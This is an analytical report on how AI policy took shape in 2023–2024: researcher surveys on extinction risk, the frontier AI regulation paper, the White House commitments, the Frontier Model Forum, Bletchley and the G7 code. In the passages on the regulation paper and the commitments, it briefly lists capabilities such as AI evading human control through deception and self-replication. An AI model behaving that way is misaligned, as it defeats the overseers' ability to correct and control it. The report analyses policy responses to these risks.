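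The answers to the first two wordings cannot both be accurate. Extinction from failure to control AI is one kind of AI-caused extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI-caused extinction in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

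The figures are too unstable to use as forecasts, but they are useful as a record of opinion. In October 2023, people who published AI research did not generally dismiss extinction as a fantasy. A year of public alarm had not made them more pessimistic either. The median answers to the two wordings repeated from the 2022 survey had not changed, and the mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome had fallen from 14% to 9%. The letters of 2023 do not seem to have changed most AI researchers' views, though they may have influenced what politicians and journalists discussed.

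### AI researchers are not all safety researchers

Safety researchers mainly try to reduce the risks of AI systems, while most AI researchers try to make the systems more capable or apply them. A policymaker who heard that "AI researchers" feared extinction might have had either group in mind. Grace and colleagues surveyed the whole field and did not report separate results for safety researchers.

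The nearest substitute is a question about how much respondents had thought about the issue. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Careful thought might lead to concern, but as Grace and colleagues point out, it is equally possible that concerned people spend more time thinking about the subject. Many people who think hard about AI risk do no research on it, so the 9% is at best a rough guide to what safety researchers believed.

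The wider field was far from agreeing with the pause letter about what to do. When asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower". The question was about five years of progress rather than a six-month halt, but the answers give little reason to think that a pause had majority support. About 55% also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

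Expanding safety research was far more popular, with 70% wanting society to give it higher priority. When Grace and colleagues described the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals, 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field, but most did not consider it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. A forum that recommended more safety research and opposed a pause could therefore truthfully say that many AI researchers agreed, though this evidence did not show that safety researchers did.

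### A fear that all sides shared

Malgieri and Kamath describe a perceived split in the 2023 debate between people, mainly from the technology industry, who stressed existential risk, and scholars and activists who stressed immediate harms to democracy and human rights, including misinformation. The survey gives little support for a division between industry and universities. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among respondents in both industry and academia. Bengio and Russell, who signed the pause letter, were professors. Executives may still have talked about extinction more often in public, which a survey of private opinion would not detect.

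False content ranked first among the concerns of both the G7 governments and AI authors, and it was the first danger in the pause letter's list of questions, so this concern did not follow the supposed split. In March 2023, before any of the forums had published recommendations on generative AI, OpenAI published a safety assessment of GPT-4. Malgieri and Kamath's summary of it lists disinformation alongside the spread of weapons, cyberattacks and effects on employment.

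A forum that stressed misinformation therefore shared a concern that almost everyone else had expressed. The G7 governments had held the same view for at least four months when the WEF's Global Risks Report ranked misinformation as the top short-term risk in January 2024, so agreement between a forum and a government on this point is not evidence of influence.

The word "misinformation" could also cover different worries. The G7 leaders were thinking partly of manipulation from abroad. Companies that use generative AI worried more about its mistakes. In a McKinsey survey that Malgieri and Kamath cite, organisations counted inaccuracy, cybersecurity and intellectual property among the relevant risks. The WEF's alliance used "misinformation" in much the same way in its January 2024 paper on business uses. A ministry and a company might therefore both have put "misinformation" first but wanted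 quite different responses to it.

The forums' omissions are more revealing than their stress on misinformation. The WEF's recommendations of June 2023 did not mention weapons, although OpenAI had listed them in March and 73% of AI authors would express serious concern about engineered viruses in October, so business was not merely echoing the experts on that subject. The WEF did recommend support for affected workers, whereas the G7 leaders had left employment off their list of topics in May and their ministers did not name it among the key concerns in September. If governments later took up employment in the forums' terms, that would be better evidence that the forums shaped the agenda than anything they published about misinformation.

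## Frontier developers organise, July to November 2023

The WEF's recommendations of June 2023 did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Five weeks later, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test whether new models could help with weapons, hack or copy themselves. The usual word for such models was "frontier", and by November it appeared in the names of an industry body and a British government taskforce, and in the declaration of an international summit.

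### The paper on frontier AI regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for regulating frontier AI models separately. OpenAI posted the paper on its website on 6 July (*Frontier AI regulation*, 2023). The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities are helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

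Eight of the 24 authors worked at AI developers: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, and one each at Microsoft and Cohere's research lab. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at a law firm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employed three of the six lead authors. According to a note in the paper, authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim.

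The argument rests on three difficulties. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. It is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is widely used. Models can also spread quickly, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. If this is right, rules that apply only to particular uses come too late, and regulators need to see what is happening while a company is still developing the model. IBM had recommended the opposite approach to the Senate in May.

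Anderljung and colleagues wanted official safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and enforcement, possibly through licences. They wrote that self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". Their paper, which had many company authors, proposed more government control than the companies accepted later that month. A commentary on the online forum LessWrong, also headed *Frontier AI Regulation*, welcomed the paper but called its proposals unambitious.

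### The White House commitments

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments cover testing, information sharing, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for outsiders who find flaws, content provenance, public reporting, research on social risks, and uses of AI for the public good. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

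The text does not mention disinformation, although the G7 governments had ranked it as their top concern. The nearest commitment is to mark AI-generated sound and images. The only commitment about work is to support the education and training of students and workers.

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. Much of the agreement therefore did not cover the products people were using in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed in September, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Without that change, the commitments that mention particular models might never have applied to a smaller developer.

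The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said they were valuable but must lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House created no body to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

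### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days later, on 26 July, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its four objectives, according to the joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), were to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and others, and support applications that address society's greatest challenges. The founders also planned to establish a charter, funding and an advisory board.

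An organisation could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and was willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The announcement did not specify who would judge whether a commitment was strong. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Forum's definition of a frontier model differs from the one in the July paper, which turns on danger.

| Text | Date in 2023 | What counts |
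|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | 6 July | A highly capable foundation model that could be severely dangerous |
| White House commitments | 21 July | A generative model more powerful overall than any already released |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July | A large model that exceeds the most advanced existing ones and can do many kinds of task |
| British government | October | A general-purpose model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced ones and can do many kinds of task |

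Read literally, the Forum's definition excludes a model once its developer releases it, because the model then counts as an existing one. The founders presumably meant the leading models of the day. It matters more that the definition changed the criterion from danger to relative capability. The most capable models are easier to identify than the dangerous ones, but the Forum's definition does not cover an older model that turns out to help with weapons.

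The White House text came before the Forum, so it may have influenced the Forum but could not have been drawn from it. The second commitment requires each company to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, and the founders had one ready within five days. The Forum's fourth objective also repeats, almost word for word, the commitments' list of great challenges, from climate change to early cancer detection. Five days is a short time to agree on a new organisation, so the companies had probably planned it while they were negotiating with the White House.

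Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, said the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that regulators would always know less than the companies about how a system was built. Fagan thought that lawmakers should use the Forum's knowledge with caution, and that they, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

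### The Partnership on AI's guidance

On 24 October 2023 the Partnership on AI, whose members also include universities, charities and media organisations, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment. A developer chooses a type of model, from narrow to frontier, and a type of release, such as open access or access through the developer's own service. The guidance then shows which of its 22 guidelines apply to that combination.

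For frontier models, the Partnership advised developers to begin with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider open release only after gaining confidence that they could manage the risks. It took this position despite its mixed membership, whereas the WEF's Presidio framework, three months later, made no such recommendation. The advice suited companies that already sold access to closed models better than it suited Meta, which let others download its models. But the guidelines were voluntary and could not stop Meta or anyone else from releasing a model.

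### Bletchley Park and a borrowed definition

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. A smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments would test new models before and after release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Britain also turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

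The British government had used the word "frontier" before the July paper or the Forum appeared. When it announced the summit on 7 June, it said the meeting would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". So the Forum did not introduce the word, but there is a better case that it supplied the definition.

The British definition came in October, three months after the Forum's, so it could have drawn on the Forum's wording. Both refer to models that can "perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare a model's capabilities with those "present in" the most advanced models at the time. The British text adds "match or" before "exceed", which corrects a flaw in the Forum's definition that excluded every released model. The July paper is not an obvious source, because it defines such models by the danger they could pose.

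Influence is easier to trace to the Forum's founders than to the Forum itself. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, two months before the Forum existed. Before the summit, the government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued its own *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier developers, cited that document alongside the European Union's AI Act.

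In March 2023 a British government white paper proposed that existing regulators oversee the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In April the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. By November the government was concentrating on the most capable models, whatever their use. The companies wanted this attention, but so did the academics who signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. The borrowed definition is good evidence that companies influenced the framing, but weaker evidence that they put the subject on Britain's agenda.

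### A worked example: the G7 code of conduct

On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code is voluntary, like the White House commitments, and eight of its eleven actions follow those commitments closely.

| White House commitment | G7 action | What they share | What the G7 added or changed |
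|---|---|---|---|
| 1: testing by internal and external teams | 1 | Wording on weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication | Nuclear risks, disinformation, human rights, chain reactions |
| 2: information sharing | 4 | A duty to "establish or join" a mechanism for common standards | "Frontier AI safety" becomes the safety, security and trustworthiness of advanced systems |
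| 3: security of model weights | 6 | A run of 20 identical words on insider threats | Physical security and a process for managing vulnerabilities |
| 4: rewards for finding flaws | 2 | "Bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Monitoring for incidents and misuse after release |
| 5: provenance of sound and images | 7, part of 10 | Data that identify the model but need not identify the user | All AI-generated content; telling people when they are dealing with a machine |
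| 6: public reports | 3 | A nearly identical title | Risks to human rights |
| 7: research on social risks | 8 | Protecting children; managing risks so that society gets the benefits | Democratic values, intellectual property, disinformation, environmental effects |
| 8: society's greatest challenges | 9 | Climate, health, and education for students and workers | The United Nations' development goals |
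| None | 5 | | Policies on governance, risk and privacy |
| None | 11 | | Data quality, personal data and copyright |

The commitments came fourteen weeks before the code, so the G7 had time to use them. The G7's ministers did not agree to develop a code until 7 September.

The line on cyberattacks shows that the two versions were not written separately. They differ in one verb, but the next 27 words are identical, including a remark that such capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system" for defence. The code also contains the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", although no organisation had to sign it. The phrase makes sense in a pledge and appears to be left over from one.

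Most of the ideas had earlier sources, but the distinctive wording apparently did not. The pause letter had called for watermarks and audits in March. The OECD held an expert meeting on 31 May to contribute to the G7's work, and its *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023) reports proposals for testing before release, labels on AI-generated content and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Neither text has the sentence on cyberattacks or the one on insider threats.

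The G7 code of conduct can be traced to the White House commitments. When the White House published them, it said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, which signed the commitments, describes the code as building on existing commitments, including those made at the White House in July.

There is little evidence that the G7 code moved governments away from their prior positions. Japan, which chaired the G7, and the United States already favoured voluntary measures, and the European Union continued negotiating its binding law. No member is known to have dropped a stricter plan because of the code.

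The American text was therefore the main source of the G7 code, but this shows one government influencing others. Whether companies influenced the code depends on who drafted the American commitments. Some of the terms suit the signatories, such as the limited scope and the description of unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", but a government trying to get seven companies to sign would offer such terms even if it wrote the text itself. An early draft, or testimony from a participant in the negotiations, could settle the question.

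The G7 governments took a list that companies had already accepted and added their own priorities. In May their leaders had set up a working group on issues "from copyright to disinformation", according to the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023). The code covers both subjects, which are missing from the White House text.

One of the code's additions encourages developers to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Item 11 of the WEF's Presidio Recommendations made a similar proposal in June, but the similarity is not evidence of the WEF's influence, because the OECD's AI principles had included the idea since 2019 and the OECD's experts repeated it in May 2023.

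The code never uses the word "frontier". The G7 replaced the White House text's "frontier AI" with "advanced AI systems", even in sentences it otherwise copied. So the G7 kept the substance of the commitments but not the companies' vocabulary, which did shape British policy.

### What the official business groups asked for

The B7 had the best access to the G7 but almost no effect on the code. Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, published the B7's joint recommendations in April 2023. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida received them in person on 20 April and said he would like to use them for the Hiroshima summit, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Handing Over of the B7 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations* (2023).

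The digital chapter is mostly about moving data freely across borders. It calls on the G7 to prevent governments from requiring companies to disclose source code and algorithms. On AI, it calls for partnerships between governments and industry, and for compatible national policies that build on international standards. It does not mention generative AI, safety testing or watermarks. It recommends that each G7 member respond to disinformation "in its own way", whereas the code addressed disinformation in a common text.

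Ten days after Kishida received the recommendations, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) included an action plan to make national tools for trustworthy AI interoperable. The plan resembles the B7's request, but interoperability is a standard term in trade and technology policy, and ministries normally take months to negotiate such a plan. The route from the B7 to the G7 is easy to trace, but the other evidence is too weak to credit the B7 with the plan.

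Business at OECD was more closely involved in the detailed work. In 2021 it had begun a project on how companies apply the OECD's AI principles, and its *Implementing OECD AI principles* gave seven examples along with recommendations to governments. Its *Annual Report 2023* says the group was contributing to OECD expert groups on the future of AI and on privacy. The group also encouraged the OECD to take a "balanced perspective" on AI at work, considering opportunities as well as challenges. The report mentions the G7 process but does not record a specific request about the code.

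Individual companies could also take part through expert meetings. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had co-chaired the WEF's first summit on generative AI, co-chaired the May roundtable with Stuart Russell and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Fourteen other experts took part under the Chatham House Rule. Some written contributions warned against large regulatory regimes. Another passage proposed that regulators go beyond voluntary compliance and require companies to file risk evaluations. The code includes risk evaluations but does not make filing them mandatory. The published summary does not identify speakers, so outsiders cannot tell which side Rossi took.

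### How well the companies kept their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

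OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The mean was 53.3% in the results section of the 2025 preprint, the version used here. Abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% or 54%, and the sixteen scores listed in the text average 52.5%. By any of these figures, a typical signatory could show evidence for about half of what it had promised.

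The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the abstract's 17% fits the individual scores.) A zero means a lack of public evidence, not necessarily a broken promise, because a company might have good security and keep the details from potential thieves. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the 34% average on rewards for finding flaws, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

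Content provenance had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information on risks with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

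The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against about 40% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, including those made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Forum may have helped, but there are other explanations. Membership itself earned most members a point for sharing information on risks. All six were also large or well-funded developers that had signed in the first round. Inflection, the only other first-round company, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, but one small company's score is not enough to separate the effect of membership from that of size.

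The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but this also advertises the models, so the companies might have done it anyway. To measure the effect of the pledges, a researcher would need to know each company's practices before July 2023.

### Reports under the G7 code

Unlike the White House commitments, the G7 code eventually gained a light way to check on companies. In 2024 the OECD piloted a questionnaire that followed the code's eleven actions. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) asks, for example, how a company identifies risks and whether it offers rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and tells companies to leave out confidential information.

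The final version of the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) welcomed it as promising and noted that "leading AI developers" had informed its design. Developers therefore helped choose the questions about their own conduct, which is a clearer sign of company influence than anything in the text of the code. Their involvement may also have made the questions easier to answer sensibly.

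In September 2025 the OECD published its analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Companies described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including having test teams attack their models and using AI tools to examine other models. Large technology companies tended to have more advanced methods, especially for risks to society. Watermarks, signed metadata and similar tools were still uncommon outside some of the largest firms. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' high provenance scores, because most of the companies in their sample that generated sound or images were large.

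The OECD's analysis depends on what companies chose to report, and companies with little to show could decline to take part, so it cannot establish from twenty volunteers how most developers behave. But the reports make comparable answers public, so a journalist or regulator can later check a company's conduct against its own description.

### Did talk of extreme risk serve the companies?

The companies' sudden concern about catastrophic risks made some people suspicious. Just before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun of Meta publicly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying. On this view, fear of powerful AI would lead to rules that only rich companies could afford to follow, shutting out smaller rivals and freely available models. LeCun was not neutral either, because Meta released such models.

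Altman and Smith had asked the Senate for licensing, but the White House commitments, the G7 code and the Bletchley declaration do not include it. If the leading companies wanted licences to protect their position, they had not obtained them by November. The July version of the commitments also placed the heaviest demands on the developers of the most powerful models, who were the incumbents. The companies did benefit when governments accepted voluntary pledges, much of whose content applied to future models and not to products already on sale. However, the American and Japanese governments preferred voluntary measures anyway, so this benefit does not prove that the companies caused the outcome.

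Another complaint is that extreme risks drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the arguments on both sides. Critics argue that people worried about extinction dominate the conversation and take money and influence that should go towards addressing present harms. They add that wealthy people are free to worry about distant catastrophes because current systems rarely hurt them. Others reply that the critics dismiss the danger without good arguments, and doubt that one cause gains only at the other's expense.

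Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is misleading, because many people hold views from both and the two groups support many of the same policies. They think one of the main real disagreements is about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will regard any money spent on it as wasted. The complaint about distraction is partly a form of this older disagreement.

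In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether one concern displaces the other. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

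This is good evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff, money and time. Reading a few headlines also differs from working for months in a ministry whose leaders have made frontier risk a priority.

Government action that autumn was mixed. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported that President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the day the G7 released its code. The order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models, so attention to those models had not pushed out other subjects. The Bletchley summit had a narrower agenda and a short guest list. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Sunak that the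 summit had sidelined the communities and workers most affected by AI. In London on the first day of the summit, US Vice-President Kamala Harris argued that a faulty algorithm is an existential threat to an old person who loses their health cover because of it.

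## How a survey put misinformation at the top, January 2024

While the British government prepared for the Bletchley Park summit, the World Economic Forum asked people in its own network which dangers would do the world most harm. It published the results in *The Global Risks Report 2024* on 10 January 2024, a few days before its annual meeting in Davos. The report ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 risks over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war.

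### How the WEF produced the ranking

The WEF has published a Global Risks Report every year for nearly two decades. It thanked two long-standing partners, Marsh McLennan (an insurance broker and risk adviser) and Zurich Insurance Group, for helping to shape the "themes and narrative" of the 2024 edition. Both companies profit when organisations take risks seriously, but that doesn't explain why misinformation ranked above floods or cyberattacks.

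The survey ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023. The WEF collected answers from its own communities of business leaders, academics, officials and campaigners, not from a random sample. Its account of the method does not give the number of people invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The WEF received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490, after removing duplicates and responses from anyone who took less than two minutes or answered only questions about themselves.

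Of those 1,490 people, 48% worked in the private sector, 19% in academia, 12% in government, 10% in civil society and 9% in international organisations. Of the same group, 56% came from Europe and North America, and 61% were men. The WEF calls them experts, but it asked all of them about every risk, so a climate scientist could score cyberattacks.

For its main ranking, the WEF asked respondents to rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. It then ranked the risks by the simple average of their scores. Only 1,312 people scored any risks, so the usual description of the ranking as the view of nearly 1,500 experts slightly overstates the number.

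Ranks also don't show how close the average scores were. On a seven-point scale, misinformation scored 4.7 over a two-year horizon, and armed conflict between states, in fifth place, scored 4.2. About 54% of respondents gave misinformation a 5 or higher, against 41% for armed conflict. That difference is real, but smaller than "the world's top risk" suggests.

### Where the other AI risks came

The survey had no single item for frontier risk, so the dangers that worried the signatories of the extinction statement fell under several headings.

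| Item in the survey | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 |
| Cyber insecurity | 4 | 8 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 30 | 27 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear hazards | 31 | 26 |

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" meant any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not. An article on the WEF's website, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing*, lists mass job losses, military use, cyberattacks, bias and the spread of false information among them. This survey item therefore overlapped with at least three others. Someone who had given misinformation a 7 because of deepfakes might not have counted deepfakes again under AI.

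The low rank for unemployment does not show how much respondents worried about AI taking jobs. The survey's definition of unemployment covered stagnant wages and the loss of workers' rights as well as displacement by automation. A separate item on inequality and lack of economic opportunity ranked sixth over two years.

The report's text went further on frontier risk than the WEF's June 2023 recommendations. It warned that generative AI could help people develop tools "from malware to biological weapons", and called on companies to show restraint when releasing frontier models. But a reader who saw only the list of two-year risks would have concluded that false content was urgent and that almost every other AI issue could wait.

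### A rise of fifteen places

A year earlier, misinformation had ranked 16th of 32 risks over a two-year horizon, according to BizPac Review's *World Economic Forum lists misinformation as a top risk threatening the world* (2023). ChatGPT and the approaching 2024 elections are obvious explanations for the rise, but the WEF had also changed the list. It added seven risks, merged some, rewrote names and definitions, and removed three risks that described failures of governance, including the failure to mitigate climate change.

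Removing three items can lift another by three places at most, so the deletions cannot account for a rise of fifteen. Rewording is harder to rule out as a cause. The 2024 definition covered persistent false information that spreads widely and shifts public opinion "in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". Because this definition assumes that the false information changes opinion, a respondent who thought false content rarely persuades anybody could still have scored it highly. The WEF says it kept the basic concept of each risk broadly the same, but comparisons between years are still rough.

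Splitting an item can matter more. Before 2023 the survey had one item for the adverse outcomes of all frontier technologies, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Suppose a respondent would give AI a 6 and the rest a 3. If asked about them all together, that respondent might answer 4 or 5, which would hide both opinions. After the WEF separated them, AI ranked sixth on the ten-year horizon and the other frontier technologies ranked 24th. Some of AI's new prominence in the long-term ranking therefore came from listing it separately.

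### Two questions about false content

The report also contains an often-quoted result from a different question, on which 53% of respondents chose AI-generated misinformation as a likely crisis in 2024.

| | Severity question | Crisis question |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Score the "likely impact (severity)" of every risk | Choose up to five risks "most likely to present a material crisis" worldwide |
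| Period | Two years and ten years | 2024 only |
| Length of list | 34 | 20 |
| Name of the item | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" |
| Result | First over two years, fifth over ten | Second, with 53%, behind extreme weather with 66% |

The severity question covered false content from any source, and its definition did not mention AI. The crisis question's only option on false content was limited to content made with AI, and no other option mentioned AI. Apart from that option, respondents who worried about politicians' lies, or about AI in general, could record that worry only in a free-text box. The 53% probably includes some people with each worry.

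The list also affected the results for supply chains, because it split disruptions into three options: critical goods (25%), food (18%) and energy (14%). If nobody chose more than one of these, 57% of respondents chose a supply-chain crisis, more than chose misinformation. If everyone who chose food or energy also chose critical goods, the figure was 25%. The published percentages cannot show where between those limits the true figure lies.

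News coverage merged the two questions. The headline of Chan's Associated Press report, *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*, combined the top rank from one with "AI" from the other. The WEF encouraged this. In *How to navigate an era of disruption, disinformation, and division*, its managing director, Zahidi (2024), attributed the top rank partly to open access to increasingly sophisticated technologies. She suggested watermarks, new laws on synthetic content, standards for responsible media and teaching people to judge what they read.

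Zahidi's article is a clear case of framing. Respondents had expressed worry about false content of every kind, and the WEF named generative AI as a main cause and proposed remedies to match. The report itself expressed less confidence in one of those remedies, labeling, noting that consumers often cannot see digital labels and that a fabricated video can still move people even with a warning attached.

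### Business leaders gave a different answer

The results for separate groups suggest that the ranking did not simply reflect what companies feared, even though nearly half the respondents worked in business. Respondents from each group (business, government, academia, civil society and international organisations) ranked misinformation first or second among risks for the next two years, and only extreme weather ever ranked above it. Misinformation would therefore have finished no lower than second however the WEF had weighted the five groups.

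The groups differed more on other subjects. Business and government respondents gave economic risks higher priority than the other groups did. On the crisis question, the top three concerns included cyberattacks for business respondents and the cost of living for government respondents. But all the respondents belonged to the WEF's network, so their agreement does not show that officials or campaigners elsewhere thought the same.

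A much larger survey in the same report gives reason to doubt that ranking. Between April and August 2023, the WEF asked over 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies which five risks were most likely to threaten their country in the next two years. Misinformation came first only in India. It reached the top five in six other countries: Czechia, El Salvador, Ireland, Pakistan, Romania and Saudi Arabia. It was sixth in the United States, eleventh in Britain and 22nd in South Africa, all three of which had elections coming. Economic downturn came first in more than half of the economies.

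The two surveys are not directly comparable, because one asked about the world and the other about the respondent's own country. People often think a problem is worse elsewhere, and they may think so about misinformation. Even so, the executives asked about threats to their own country mostly named recession, inflation and a shortage of workers.

### The dispute among researchers

The ranking quickly drew ridicule. The pollster Nate Silver called the people surveyed "idiots", and Elon Musk attacked the whole concept of misinformation, according to Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*. UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024) described another case of "elite panic", in which traditional gatekeepers become alarmed whenever a new technology gives the public more access to information. The Cato Institute's *Misleading panic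 over misinformation* also drew a comparison with earlier moral panics and recommended giving users more control over what they see.

Critics complained mainly about who gets to decide what is false. The WEF had itself warned that governments could use the fight against falsehood to silence journalists and opponents, but its survey respondents ranked censorship and surveillance 21st among risks over the next two years.

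Some researchers doubted the ranking on other grounds. The philosopher Daniel Williams had already argued in *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease* that false beliefs often grow out of deeper problems. If people accept a conspiracy theory because they distrust public institutions, removing the theory leaves the distrust in place. Sceptics add that political persuasion is difficult, and that the people who consume most of the false content tend to agree with it already. In the Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?*, the researcher Sacha Altay said that most people take little interest in political news and turn to mainstream outlets when they want it. On this view, generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but scarcity never limited the influence of such content.

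In February, van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky (2024) replied in *Disinformation threatens global elections* that misinformation can be both symptom and disease. Nearly 70% of Republicans still believed in 2022 that the 2020 election had been stolen, and the three scholars asked how millions of people could have come to believe this if Donald Trump had never claimed it. They also noted that nearly a quarter of elections are decided by a margin of under 3%, so a campaign can affect the result without persuading many people.

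Van der Linden and colleagues' most striking figures come from a study of people who had voted for Barack Obama. In 2016, 89% of those who believed none of the fake headlines about Hillary Clinton voted for her, compared with 17% of those who believed at least two. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that this does not prove cause and effect. People who had already turned against Clinton would have been readier to believe bad stories about her.

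Lewandowsky and van der Linden also co-wrote the Scientific American article, which has stronger evidence of harm. Before the pandemic, registered Republicans and Democrats died at equal rates. Once COVID vaccines were widely available, excess death rates were up to 43% higher among Republicans, and the gap almost disappeared in the counties where most people were vaccinated. The article blames politicians and television networks that discredited the vaccines. This is a good reason to take misinformation seriously, but it offers little evidence about generative AI, which played no part in that campaign.

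Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) called the fight against misinformation urgent in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, published in Nature that June. But a paper in the same issue found that exposure to misinformation was "low" and "concentrated among a narrow fringe", as Scientific American later reported.

*Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024) attributes much of this contradiction to definitions. The finding of low exposure comes from a paper that counted false claims from unreliable clickbait sites, which few people visit. If misinformation also includes fiercely partisan material from mainstream outlets, it reaches far more people and its effects look much larger. Pasquetto and colleagues advise researchers to study when and how misinformation affects particular groups instead of asking whether it matters.

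The summary of another Nature article, *Misinformation might sway elections* (Adam, 2024), makes a similar distinction between changing people's political opinions, which is hard, and nudging their behaviour, which is easier. For example, a false message about the date of an election could keep a voter at home without changing their opinions.

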